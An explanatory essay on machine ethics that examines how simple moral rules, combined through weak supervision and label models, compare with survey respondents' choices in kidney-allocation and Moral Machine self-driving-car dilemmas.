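# Moral rules learned from preference data, and how well they agree with survey respondents

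## What is being compared: choices, stated rules and fitted models

Machine ethics is the part of artificial-intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into automated decisions, such as which patient should get a donated organ or whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable crash. Moral philosophers disagree about such cases, so many researchers ask members of the public to choose between options and train a model to predict their answers. Some have proposed a shortcut, which is to write a few simple rules such as "choose the younger patient", count each rule's output as a vote on each case, and train the model on the outcome of the votes. How well the shortcut works depends on the comparison used, because a survey of moral choices can yield several kinds of result.

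*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question was a pairwise comparison, in which workers chose which of two fictional patients should get the one available kidney. In one pair, the first patient was 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis, and the second was 70 and had one drink a month. Neither had any other major health problem.

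A respondent who picks the 30-year-old has given a *measured preference*, a recorded choice with no reason attached. If then asked how they decided, they may give a *stated rule*, such as always choosing the younger patient and considering drinking only when the ages are equal. Steed and Williams (2020), in *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making*, read the explanations people wrote in the kidney survey and found that most gave a ranked series of rules like this. For anyone who follows the age-first rule, the amount of drinking makes no difference in the dilemma above, because the patients' ages differ.

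The *fitted model* need not describe how any one respondent decides. Freedman and colleagues pooled everybody's choices and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient profile *i* a positive score p_i and sets the probability that a respondent prefers *i* to *j* at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The scores are 0.103 for the young heavy drinker and 0.070 for the older light drinker, which gives the young one a probability of about 60%. If the young patient drank as little as the older one, the probability would be about 93%. Drinking therefore has a large effect in the model, although many respondents may have followed a rule that ignores it in this case. For example, if six respondents in ten put age first and four in ten put drinking first, the pooled model will show a trade-off between age and drinking that none of them made.

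The same team also fitted a more constrained version of the model, with a weight for each attribute instead of a free score for each profile. The published table lists this version's scores against the wrong profiles. In a model of this kind, the score for a patient with two drawbacks must equal the product of the scores for each drawback alone, and the printed numbers satisfy this only when read in order of profile number. With the table corrected, this version also gives the young drinker about 60%. The two models therefore make the same prediction about this dilemma despite their different structures, and we can't tell from either prediction how any one person reached an answer.

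### Why anyone would want the rules

The most practical reason is to save respondents' time. Three features with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and respondents in the kidney survey needed about seven minutes on average to judge all of them. Ten such features would make 1,024 patients and 523,776 pairs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who also use kidney allocation as their test case in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, concede that asking about every conflict soon becomes infeasible. They propose studying a few features at a time and asking only about the most informative conflicts. That would save time without any stated rules, so time alone is not enough reason to prefer the shortcut.

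A better argument for writing rules is that expertise is scarce. Most people can choose between two imaginary patients, but some decisions need knowledge that few people have, and those few don't have time to label thousands of cases. Steed and Williams point to an earlier experiment by the developers of Snorkel, a software library for combining rules, who taught several domain experts to write rules as code in a two-day workshop. On a bioinformatics classification problem, a few of these rules produced better accuracy than hand-labelling by Mechanical Turk workers. The parallel with moral choices is loose, though, because a bioinformatics question usually has an answer that an expert is more likely to know, and there is no established answer to who should get a kidney.

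People also want decisions that they can read and contest. The organisers of *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, a 2020 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, complained that people whom a model classifies often have no means to dispute the outcome. A patient denied a kidney under the rule "choose the patient who drinks less" can at least argue that drinking did not cause the disease, or that it should not count. Several thousand recorded choices give the patient no stated rule to dispute. Freedman and colleagues similarly argue that if operators don't know why a system treats an act as wrong, they can neither justify a controversial decision nor tell when the system has gone wrong.

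It is less clear that the shortcut delivers this. In their tests, Steed and Williams finished by training a random forest, a classifier that combined the outputs of 100 decision trees. That is too many for a patient to read through, so the final model is much harder to understand than the rules that went into it. Two of the reasons for wanting rules were also still unconfirmed. In the slides for their July 2020 talk, Steed and Williams listed as future work whether people trust such models more and how the method performs where expertise is rare.

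### Between fixed rules and learned models

Researchers in machine ethics have long sorted their systems into two families. In *top-down* systems, the designers choose a moral theory or a set of rules and the machine applies it. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Jeremy, a 2005 program that implements a simple utilitarianism. For each possible action, the user enters roughly how much pleasure or displeasure it would cause each person affected and how likely that is. Jeremy then returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. Anyone can follow the calculation, but designers of top-down systems must encode everything relevant by hand, and real situations tend to contain something they left out.

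Designers must also pick the theory, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the biggest problem, since it is hard to justify one set of principles to people who hold another. Steed and Williams worry that designers hold power even when they consult the people concerned, because the designers still interpret what they heard and turn it into rules.

*Bottom-up* systems learn from examples of human judgment. Their main attraction is that they can answer in situations that no designer foresaw. But they are opaque, and they are affected by whatever biases the examples contain. Zhong and colleagues report that members of the public who tried Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of everyday moral judgments, complained of inconsistent and offensive answers and found that they could change a verdict by rewording the question. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) warn that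 predicting moral decisions more accurately does not always lead to a better understanding of them. They propose an iterative procedure that uses machine learning to produce a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

Most of the relevant work falls between the two families, and methods differ in what they take directly from people and what they estimate statistically. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. They kept the three most popular categories (age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health) and then estimated their weights from a second group's choices.

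Steed and Williams would ask more of participants at the start by having them supply *heuristics*, simple decision rules that each use part of the information and may give no answer. A program then applies the heuristics to unlabelled comparisons and combines their outputs into labels, which are used to train a standard model. Training on imperfect labels like these is called *weak supervision*. The method is top-down because it starts with human-readable rules, and bottom-up because a statistical procedure resolves conflicts between them and extends the result to new cases.

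The opening dilemma shows how much the result may depend on that procedure. The three most common rules in the kidney survey were to choose the younger patient, the one who drinks less, and the one without other health problems. Here the age rule favours the 30-year-old, the drinking rule favours the 70-year-old, and the health rule favours neither because both are otherwise healthy. The vote is tied, so something other than the rules has to break the tie, such as their popularity among respondents. The tie-breaker then settles the trade-off between age and drinking, which a survey of raw choices would have measured directly.

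### From experts to affected users

*Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making* has three versions, dated 5 May, 8 July and 2 December 2020, and its central idea changed between them. In the first abstract, Steed and Williams relied on domain experts instead of a representative survey, but in the final one they propose collecting ranked heuristics from "a focused sample of affected users". The paper's venue, an ICML workshop on the power designers hold over the people their systems affect, may explain part of the change. The December version also fixed a bug in the figure that plots agreement on the kidney data against the number of respondents, so it is the one to use for results.

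The change of wording alters what would count as success. Agreement with respondents is a natural test of rules from affected users, because the authority of those rules comes from the users' stake in the outcome. If a user's rule departs from what the same person chooses in concrete cases, either the rule has failed to represent them or they did not mean the choice. Agreement is a rather odd test of rules from experts, whose authority comes from knowledge, because when an expert's rule departs from public opinion, the public may be mistaken.

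The final text retains some of its earlier form, since one step of the workflow is still to check whether each rule expresses "the expert's decision logic". More importantly, the experiments did not collect rules from affected users. For self-driving cars, Steed and Williams wrote the rules themselves from published survey results, explicitly assuming that respondents, if asked, would have reported rules in line with their choices. For kidneys, they had people's own explanations, but these came from Mechanical Turk workers rather than from patients, donors or surgeons. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether simple rules can stand in for survey answers, but much less about participation by the people whom an allocation system would affect.

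### Three questions and one limit

Most studies report whether the rules reproduce respondents' choices, which is the easiest thing to check. Researchers take comparisons that respondents have already answered and count how often the rules, or a model trained on them, give the same answer. The share of matches is the agreement, which many papers call accuracy.

High agreement cannot show that a fitted model uses the same rules people use, because different rules can give the same answers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether age is just a proxy for life expectancy. If every patient in a survey is either 30 or 70, "choose the younger" and "choose the one with more years ahead" will pick the same patient in nearly every pair. Only a new survey that varies life expectancy separately from age could tell the two rules apart. Asking people directly is not a reliable solution either. Sinnott-Armstrong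 and Skorburg have the impression, which they don't present as a measured result, that people are better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight each should have in a conflict. In their view, one of the main benefits of collecting both people's stated views and their choices is being able to compare what people say should sway them with what does.

*Do they lead to the same decisions?* A deployed system seldom answers isolated pairwise comparisons. The kidney exchange that Freedman and colleagues simulated matches many patients and donors at once, and it uses the scores only to break ties between solutions that give the largest possible number of transplants. When they replaced the fitted scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the matches hardly changed. Large differences between models may therefore not affect which patients are matched. But two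 models that agree on 90 out of 100 comparisons can still differ in an important way if one of them decides against the older person in all ten disagreements.

These comparisons all measure how well a system matches respondents' answers, which is a descriptive standard. Zhong and colleagues separate this from normative evaluation, which tests a system against a set of ethical guidelines, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Among the researchers who collected the kidney data, Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg deny that any survey can establish which features of patients really should count. High agreement can also reflect bias, because people are sometimes swayed by race or gender in ways they themselves reject. This is one reason the kidney survey did not mention race. If it had, and race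 had influenced the answers, rules that left race out would have scored lower than rules that reproduced the bias.

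## How a set of rules becomes a decision model

Steed and Williams borrowed their method from research on extracting facts from scientific text, where labelled examples are expensive because experts have to write the labels. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that experts write short programs instead. Each program labels part of the data and makes some mistakes, and a statistical model estimates how reliable each program is. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) described the software library that Steed and Williams used. Across two collaborations with government agencies and four public datasets, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

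Applied to moral choices, the method has five steps:

1. Ask each participant for the rules they decide by, ranked if possible.
2. Write each rule as a small program, and check with the participant that it does what they meant.
3. Run every program on a set of comparisons that nobody has answered.
4. Combine the outputs into one label per comparison.
5. Train a classifier on those labels, and test it on comparisons held back for the purpose.

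Participants take part only in the first two steps, but the fourth determines how much each of their rules counts.

### Writing a rule as code

A *labelling function* is a rule written as code that votes for one option or abstains. For two patients A and B, the most common rule in the kidney survey might look like this:

```
choose_younger(A, B):
    if age(A) < age(B): return +1    # vote for A
    if age(A) > age(B): return -1    # vote for B
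    return 0                         # same age: abstain
```

The last line is important because if both patients are 30, age gives no reason to prefer either, and a guess would only add noise. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that performance fell by 25.6 points when random votes replaced abstentions in the paper's own system for combining rules.

Writing the code also requires decisions that the plain sentence left open, such as whether a patient of 30 counts as "younger" than one of 31. The kidney survey used only two ages, so this never came up, but with real patients somebody would have to set a threshold. It is also easy to make small mistakes. The sample function in Steed and Williams' slides, written for self-driving cars and described as "Save the most human lives", counts the people saved if the car intervenes and if it does not, and picks the larger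 number. The printed code has no line for abstaining. If the function it calls is the usual Python one of that name, it returns the first option in a tie, so the rule could favour one option even when both save the same number of people. The second step of the workflow is partly meant to catch such problems.

Two numbers describe how a finished rule behaves:

coverage = (comparisons on which the rule votes) / (all comparisons)

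agreement = (comparisons on which the rule votes for the respondent's choice) / (comparisons on which the rule votes)

The second formula ignores abstentions, so a rule can have high agreement even if it applies to very few questions. In the kidney survey, four of the eight patient profiles are young and four are old. The age rule therefore applies to 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs, a coverage of 57%. The rules about drinking and health have the same coverage.

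Giving up some coverage for accuracy can be worthwhile. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, rewrote some existing rules for recognising interactions between chemicals and proteins in research abstracts, with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. The new rules covered 81% of cases instead of 86%, but their answers were right 63% of the time instead of 55%. A model trained only on hand labels needed about 1,600 of them to match a model that also used the new rules, compared with about 800 for the old rules.

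### Counting and weighting the votes

Write λ_j for the vote of rule j, which is +1 for patient A, −1 for patient B and 0 for an abstention. Majority vote takes the sign of the sum:

label = sign(λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_m)

A majority vote of the three common kidney rules settles 22 of the 28 pairs. In 12 of these, the patients differ in only one feature, so only one rule applies. In another seven, two or three rules apply and all favour the same patient, and in the other three the vote is two to one. The remaining six pairs are ties, including the one between the young heavy drinker and the older light drinker, both otherwise healthy.

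Equal votes make little sense if some rules are much better guides than others. Suppose we know each rule's accuracy a, the probability that its vote is right. Suppose also that the rules err independently, so that for a given right answer, a mistake by one rule tells us nothing about whether another is mistaken. If both options start out equally likely, a vote from a rule with accuracy a multiplies the odds of its option by a/(1 − a). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best possible decision is a weighted vote:

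label = sign(w_1λ_1 + w_2λ_2 + … + w_mλ_m), where w_j = log(a_j / (1 − a_j))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this result to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. A rule that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and a rule that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side. If all the rules are equally accurate, the formula reduces to majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for combining the answers of several language models.

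In an example dilemma, patient A is young but drinks heavily and has other health problems, while patient B is old, drinks little and has no other health problems. The accuracies below show how often each rule matched respondents' choices in the kidney survey.

| Rule | Vote | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the younger patient | +1 (A) | 0.832 | 1.60 |
| Choose the patient who drinks less | −1 (B) | 0.788 | 1.31 |
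| Choose the patient with no other health problems | −1 (B) | 0.610 | 0.45 |

The weighted sum is 1.60 − 1.31 − 0.45 = −0.16, so the kidney goes to B, the older patient. If the rules erred independently, B would have about a 54% probability of being the right answer. The result is fragile, because A would have won if the age rule had matched respondents more than 85.3% of the time instead of 83.2%. The accuracies are also averages over the 16 pairs on which each rule votes, so we can't infer from them what respondents chose in this pair.

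Across the whole survey, the weights change the outcome only in the six ties, where the more accurate rule wins. In the three pairs that split the rules two to one, the majority wins, as it would in an unweighted vote. Any other weights in the same order would produce the same 28 labels, provided that no rule outweighed the other two together.

Many respondents would nevertheless reject the label in this dilemma. Anyone who puts age first would give the kidney to A. They would be following a *lexicographic rule*, which decides by the most important feature and uses the next only to break a tie. A weighted vote can reproduce this rule only if each weight is larger than all the lower weights combined, and here 1.60 is less than 1.31 + 0.45.

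A simple alternative is to run the rules in order and take the first answer. Ratner and colleagues and their collaborators had built systems this way before data programming, and the 2016 paper compared the two approaches on three text-extraction tasks. Combining the votes statistically raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 2.34 points on average. That is a good reason to prefer weighting when the text has a right answer and the order of the rules is only a programmer's guess, but a weaker one in the kidney case, where the order was part of how respondents said they decided. Steed and Williams don't report trying the ordered version.

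### Estimating accuracy without labels

The weights in the table depend on respondents' choices, which the method is meant to work without. A *label model* combines the rules' votes into one label. It can estimate the rules' accuracies from how often they agree with one another.

Let y be the unknown right answer, +1 or −1. The product λ_1y is +1 when rule 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is a_1 − (1 − a_1), or 2a_1 − 1. We can't compute this directly because we don't know y. But if we multiply two votes together, y drops out, because y² = 1 and therefore λ_1λ_2 = (λ_1y)(λ_2y). If the rules err independently, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

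E[λ_1λ_2] = (2a_1 − 1)(2a_2 − 1)

The left side is the share of comparisons on which the two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree, counting only comparisons where both vote. A computer can work this out without asking anybody anything. Three rules provide three such equations in three unknowns. If m_12 stands for the average product of the votes of rules 1 and 2, the solution for rule 1 is:

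(2a_1 − 1)² = m_12 × m_13 / m_23

For example, suppose the three kidney rules have the accuracies in the table and err independently over a large set of comparisons. The age and drinking rules would agree on about 69% of the comparisons where both vote, so their average product would be 0.382. The averages would be 0.146 for age and health and 0.127 for drinking and health. The formula gives 0.382 × 0.146 / 0.127, or about 0.44. Its square root is 0.66, which gives the age rule an accuracy of 0.83, matching the table.

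Fu and colleagues built a label model on this calculation. Earlier versions of Snorkel searched step by step for the accuracies that made the observed votes most probable. This search gave similar quality but took much longer.

The square root could also be negative. If every rule were wrong as often as it is now right, the rules would agree with one another as often as they do now. The two situations look the same from the votes alone, so the label model requires the assumption that the rules are better than chance on the whole.

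Weak rules make the estimates much less certain, because a rule that is barely better than chance agrees with the others barely more often than chance. Fu and colleagues' upper bound on the error includes the inverse fifth power of 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the weakest rule. For the health rule, 2a − 1 is only 0.22, so this factor is about 1,900. It would be about 8 if every rule were as accurate as the age rule. The real error may be far below the bound. With many rules, Fu and colleagues can average over all the possible groups of three, but three rules form only one group. When they used one random group instead of averaging, their score fell by 23.8 points.

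On the actual kidney survey, the calculation fails. The age and drinking rules both vote on eight of the 28 pairs. They agree on four and disagree on four, so the average product of their votes is zero. The average is also zero for the other two combinations of rules, so the formula divides zero by zero. The only accuracies that fit the votes make at least two of the three rules no better than a coin flip, but respondents' choices show that all three are better than that. Adding respondents would not help, because they all judged the same 28 pairs and the rules' votes depend only on the pairs.

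The problem is the assumption that the rules make mistakes independently of one another. A label model treats the right answer as a hidden fact and each rule's vote as a noisy reading of it, so accurate rules should tend to agree. In a moral survey, researchers choose the patients' features and respondents then decide based on them. When a respondent picks the older patient, contradicting the age rule, that patient usually has some other advantage, such as drinking less. One rule's mistake therefore makes it more likely that another rule is right. This dependence cancels out the agreement that the label model needs to detect.

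The failure matters for the kidney experiment, where Steed and Williams took a majority vote and broke ties with weights from a label model. If the 28 pairs appear equally often, the votes contain no evidence about which rule should win the six ties. The software's starting values or small imbalances in the sample probably decided them. Steed and Williams also tried weighting rules by their popularity with respondents, which avoids this problem because the weights come from what people said.

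Moral comparisons have no established answer to check against, so even when the estimation works, a rule's estimated accuracy only measures how closely it matches the hidden answer that best explains the agreement among the rules. That hidden answer is a kind of consensus among the rules somebody chose to write, and respondents may not share it.

### When rules overlap

Suppose one participant contributes "choose the younger patient" and another "choose the patient with more years ahead". If age is the only clue to life expectancy, the two functions always produce the same vote. If the weighted vote counts them as separate evidence, the weight for the young patient in the dilemma above rises from 1.60 to 3.20. The label switches to A, and A's estimated probability rises from 46% to 81%, although the second rule added no information about the patients.

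Duplicates also distort the accuracy estimates. Because the two age rules never disagree, the average product of their votes is 1, and the three-rule formula gives both an accuracy of 100%. In the imagined comparisons from the last calculation, the drinking rule's estimated accuracy would fall from 79% to 69%. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten rules. Five are copies of one another and are right half the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates the accuracy of the copies at 100% and that of the good rules at 50%.

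Data programming handles dependence between rules by letting users declare that two rules are similar or that one corrects the other's mistakes. The 2018 label model in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* also has to be given the dependencies, and it beat majority vote by an average of 6.8 points on three classification problems. Snorkel can detect overlapping rules from their votes alone. The Snorkel team tested this by pooling 125 rules, many of them probably redundant, that participants in a user study had written to find married couples in news text. After allowing for the overlaps, the pooled rules reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's rules, which is encouraging for combining rules from many people.

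For moral rules, however, duplicates aren't obviously a defect. If 50 people submit the same rule for spotting married couples, the last 49 copies add no information about the text, and a label model is right to discount them. But when 50 people submit "choose the younger patient", the repetition shows how many of them hold that view, and discounting it would be like counting identical ballots once. Steed and Williams therefore weight duplicate rules by popularity. Those weights should count people, though, and they will be wrong if one person can submit the same preference in three wordings. A designer therefore has to know whether two similar rules come from two people or one, which can't be determined from the votes.

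### What the final classifier adds

After the fourth step, every comparison on which the rules reached a decision has a label. The classifier learns to predict these labels from the features of the options, and it can then answer questions on which every rule abstains. In Ratner and colleagues' work on chemicals and diseases, none of the 33 rules voted on a sentence that described myasthenia gravis "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". A neural network trained on the combined labels still correctly recognised a causal claim. During training, it could learn from other words and phrases in sentences where the rules did vote.

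Training a classifier on the rules' combined votes doesn't always improve on the votes themselves. Fu and colleagues compared their label model, which combines the votes, with the trained classifier on seven tasks, and the classifier did clearly better on four. In one of those four, the rules identified television commercials by simple cues such as the black frames before and after, and the classifier picked up subtler visual patterns. On the other three tasks, the label model nearly matched the classifier or slightly beat it, partly because some rules used outside knowledge that the classifier couldn't easily learn.

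The classifier can add nothing in the kidney survey. The two patients in a pair always differ in at least one of the three features, so at least one rule votes on every pair. The same 28 pairs are used for training and testing, so the best a random forest can do is reproduce the combined labels. The self-driving scenarios have many more features and combinations, which gives a classifier more room to generalise.

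A classifier can't recover information that the rules never used, and the theory behind data programming depends on this limit. Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of rules, extra unlabelled examples reduce the classifier's error at the same rate as extra labelled examples would in ordinary training. This is useful for moral choices because a computer can generate any number of imaginary patients. But the proof assumes that once we know the rules' votes, the remaining features add no information about the right answer.

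This could be false. For example, respondents might care more about heavy drinking in young patients than in old ones. The age rule abstains whether both patients are 30 or both are 70, so the combined labels are the same in the two cases. The classifier takes the ages as input, but these labels would not train it to treat the two pairs differently.

If nobody writes a rule for a consideration, the model may learn to weigh it in the wrong direction. Suppose a dataset records whether patients have children, and people would like to favour parents. Parents tend to be older than people without children, so the age rule will usually have voted against them. A classifier trained on those votes may learn that having children counts against a patient, and apply this even to two patients of the same age, where the age rule would abstain. The people who supplied the rules would have no reason to look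 for this effect, because none of their rules mentioned children.

The classifier may also not learn how close a vote was. Snorkel normally trains on probabilities, so a comparison that came out at 54% to 46% has very little influence in either direction. Steed and Williams instead describe a fourth step that produces a single label for each comparison. A random forest trained on these labels would treat the narrow win for the older patient the same as a unanimous vote.

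### Rules or a few more labels?

Weak supervision is still in use ten years after the first data programming paper. *SALUS* (2026) uses the same sequence of labelling functions, label model and trained classifier to find errors in tests of whether software can turn ordinary questions into database queries. The reference answers in these tests are not labelled as right or wrong, and having experts review them all would cost too much. Labelling functions can now include pretrained models as well as handwritten heuristics.

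Researchers disagree more about whether weak supervision beats simply collecting some labels. Zhu and others found that training on only 50 correctly labelled examples often did at least as well as weak supervision, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply. They confirmed the pattern on older benchmarks, where fewer than 200 labels were enough to match weak supervision on four of six tasks. They then built harder tasks, with many possible answers, very uneven answer frequencies or a need for expert knowledge. On two of these, sorting banking queries into 77 categories and product reviews into 31, training on hand-labelled data took more than 1,000 examples to match weak supervision. On a third, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, it still fell short when the available labels ran out. Zhang and colleagues also compared four ways of combining votes, and plain majority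 vote was one of the two best.

Pairwise moral choices look more like the easy tasks because there are two possible answers, respondents pick each about equally often, and the kidney questions need no special training. The comparison is imperfect, since the benchmarks consist of text and the classifiers were language models already trained on large amounts of text. Still, at the pace of the kidney survey, eight respondents would supply 224 labels in less than an hour combined. Asking people to choose already takes little time in a survey this simple, so using rules has to be justified on other grounds.

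## Choices about self-driving cars: the Moral Machine data

The kidney survey had only 28 possible pairs of patients, so respondents could judge all of them. The Moral Machine is a website, opened by MIT researchers in June 2016, where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Its designers varied nine factors, which allows about 26 million dilemmas. That is too many for any one person to judge, so they relied on a very large number of visitors to cover them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million choices by 2.3 million people up to December 2017. Steed and Williams used part of these data for the larger of their two tests.

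### The dilemmas

In every dilemma, the car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and the site has no "no preference" button.

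Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, fit against large, women against men, and high social status against low. In the gender dilemmas, the two groups differ only in sex, so a girl on one side is matched with a boy on the other. In the dilemmas about number, one side has the same characters as the other plus at least one extra. The program then sets three more factors at random: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or without a signal.

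### What an average effect measures

Awad and colleagues summarised each factor as an *average marginal component effect*, a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is the probability that respondents spare a group when it is the younger one, minus the probability when it is the older one, averaged over everything else that varies between dilemmas. The researchers turned each dilemma into two rows of data, one per group, and recorded whether the respondent spared that group. Because the dilemmas were randomised, they could estimate the effect by simply comparing the average for younger groups with the average for older ones. They also reweighted the dilemmas, because the website showed those without a crossing signal more often than the others.

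The effect for age is 0.49. Every age dilemma has one younger and one older group, and respondents must spare exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be 74.5% and 25.5%. The published effects therefore translate directly into the agreement of a simple rule:

agreement = (1 + effect) / 2

Respondents most strongly favoured sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured, less strongly, people crossing legally, executives over homeless people, fit people over large ones, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The rule "spare the younger group" should match respondents in about 74.5% of age dilemmas. The smallest of the nine effects, a preference for letting the car stay on course, is 0.06, so the rule "never swerve" would match them only 53% of the time.

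Very different populations could produce an effect of 0.49. Everybody might spare the younger group about three times in four. Alternatively, 49% of respondents might always spare the younger group, while the other 51% decide based on something unrelated to age and spare the younger group half the time. The rule "spare the younger" would match just as many choices in either population, but only about half the people in the second, and nobody in the first, could truthfully say they follow it.

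The size of an effect also depends on which groups the designers chose to pair. In the main results, young groups are only compared with older ones. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups, such as young against young, would have halved the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, even with no change in anyone's views.

### The sample and the forced choice

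The most obvious objection to the Moral Machine is that its respondents selected themselves. Of the 586,000 whose demographic details are available, only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reply that the sample resembles the people most interested in self-driving cars, who are likely to use them first. They also reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. They concede that this correction assumes older women who visited the website, for example, think like older women who didn't, and they warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive.

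Groups of respondents differed mostly in the strength of their preferences. Men and women both spared women more often, for example, but women did so by a wider margin. None of the six personal characteristics that the researchers examined, including politics and religion, reversed any of the nine average preferences. Preferences varied more between countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence. This variation is less of a problem for rules than for models with numerical weights, because a rule like "spare the younger group" gives only the direction of a preference. It becomes a problem when two rules conflict and one has to take priority.

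The forced choice also gives respondents no way to record the view that age should not count at all. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took this view in 2017, when it proposed prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that respondents could follow any framework they liked, even a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on. Someone who followed that rule would treat young and old alike, but their answers would count as a preference for inaction, and in the age dilemmas they would look like someone who favours the old half the time. The average effect therefore can't separate respondents who think age should not count from respondents who disagree about whom to favour.

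The dilemmas also specify with certainty who the characters are and whether they will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

The website did collect something close to stated rules. At the end of a session, visitors saw a summary of how much each of the nine factors had mattered in their choices. Those who took an optional survey could move nine sliders to show how much they believed each factor had mattered. Awad and colleagues did not analyse the slider answers in their article. Comparing these answers with the choices would test, on an unusually large sample, whether people's reported priorities match their behaviour. The comparison would have to allow for order, because the website randomly invited some visitors to the survey before they saw the summary and others afterwards.

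### Testing sixteen rules

Steed and Williams kept only complete sessions, which they count as 1,544,920 decisions by 51,211 respondents. They described each option by 17 numbers, such as how many women, old people, medical workers, criminals or passengers it would save. They then wrote 16 rules to express the statistically significant preferences in the Moral Machine results (their slides count 15). Two examples are "save doctors" and "do not hit the pedestrians if they are crossing legally". With a few exceptions, the rules that matched respondents most often were those for the strongest preferences.

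A simple majority vote of the rules labeled each dilemma, and weights from a label model broke ties. A random forest trained on the resulting labels for 424,419 dilemmas matched the respondent's choice in 66.8% of 106,105 test dilemmas. An identical forest trained on respondents' actual choices matched 69.8%. Respondents picked each option about equally often, so guessing would match 50%. Training on the rules' labels therefore achieved about 85% of the fully supervised model's gain over guessing (16.8 of 19.8 percentage points).

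The two forests could still have made quite different decisions. The two percentages imply that they disagreed with each other on between 3% and 63% of the test dilemmas, but Steed and Williams don't report the actual figure. If the forests disagreed often, replacing one with the other would change many outcomes while barely changing agreement with respondents.

The more serious weakness is that Steed and Williams wrote their rules to match the direction of respondents' preferences on each factor, which Awad and colleagues had already estimated. They then tested the rules on choices from the same website, many of which had probably contributed to those estimates, so a high score would partly reflect how the rules were chosen. The experiment is still useful because it shows that about three points of accuracy are lost when a designer knows the direction of each preference, ignores its size,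 and lets the rules vote. But the method is meant for cases in which nobody has collected the choices, so a designer would have to get the directions from people's own statements.

Respondents probably would not have stated all of these rules. Many people might volunteer "save humans before animals" or "save the larger group", but fewer would probably say that a car should prefer executives to homeless people or athletes to large people, even if their choices lean that way. Gender, fitness and status each account for two of the 13 dilemmas in a session. If respondents left out rules about all three, the remaining rules would apply to little besides the crossing signals, the passengers and the direction of the car in nearly half of the dilemmas. Agreement would fall, but that would not necessarily be a failure if people leave out preferences they don't endorse.

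The data handling also has problems. Steed and Williams say they debugged the rules on 20% of the responses from the test set, and they report the same size, 106,105, for the validation and test sets. We therefore can't be sure that the final test used only answers they hadn't already used for debugging. The harm is probably small, since a rule like "save doctors" has few settings to tune. They also filled in missing values for about 140,000 dilemmas with the median. A median describes a typical dilemma rather than the one the respondent saw, so this may have lowered both forests' agreement with respondents. It affects the comparison between the forests less if both used the same filled-in values.

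The counts don't quite match. The training and test sets together contain 530,524 dilemmas, about a third of the decisions that Steed and Williams started with. If their total has two rows for each dilemma, as in Awad and colleagues' analysis, the actual number of decisions would be 772,460, or a plausible 15 or so per respondent. That would still leave about 240,000 decisions unaccounted for.

### A model that had met the respondents before

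For comparison, Steed and Williams cite an accuracy of about 75% for the model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018). They had few other figures to choose from, since the researchers who built a voting system on the same data did not report its accuracy on real choices. The rules scored roughly eight points lower than the model, but the two tests were quite different.

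Kim and colleagues used an *additive model*. It gives each feature a weight, such as a value for being young or for being a doctor, and sums the weights of everyone an option would save. If u_1 is the sum for swerving and u_0 the sum for staying on course, the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_1 − u_0))

The model gives each respondent their own weights and assumes that these vary around a group average. It relies mostly on the group average when it has data on only a few of a person's choices, and less as that data grows. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who values infants highly may well value pregnant women highly too, so one choice can help estimate several weights.

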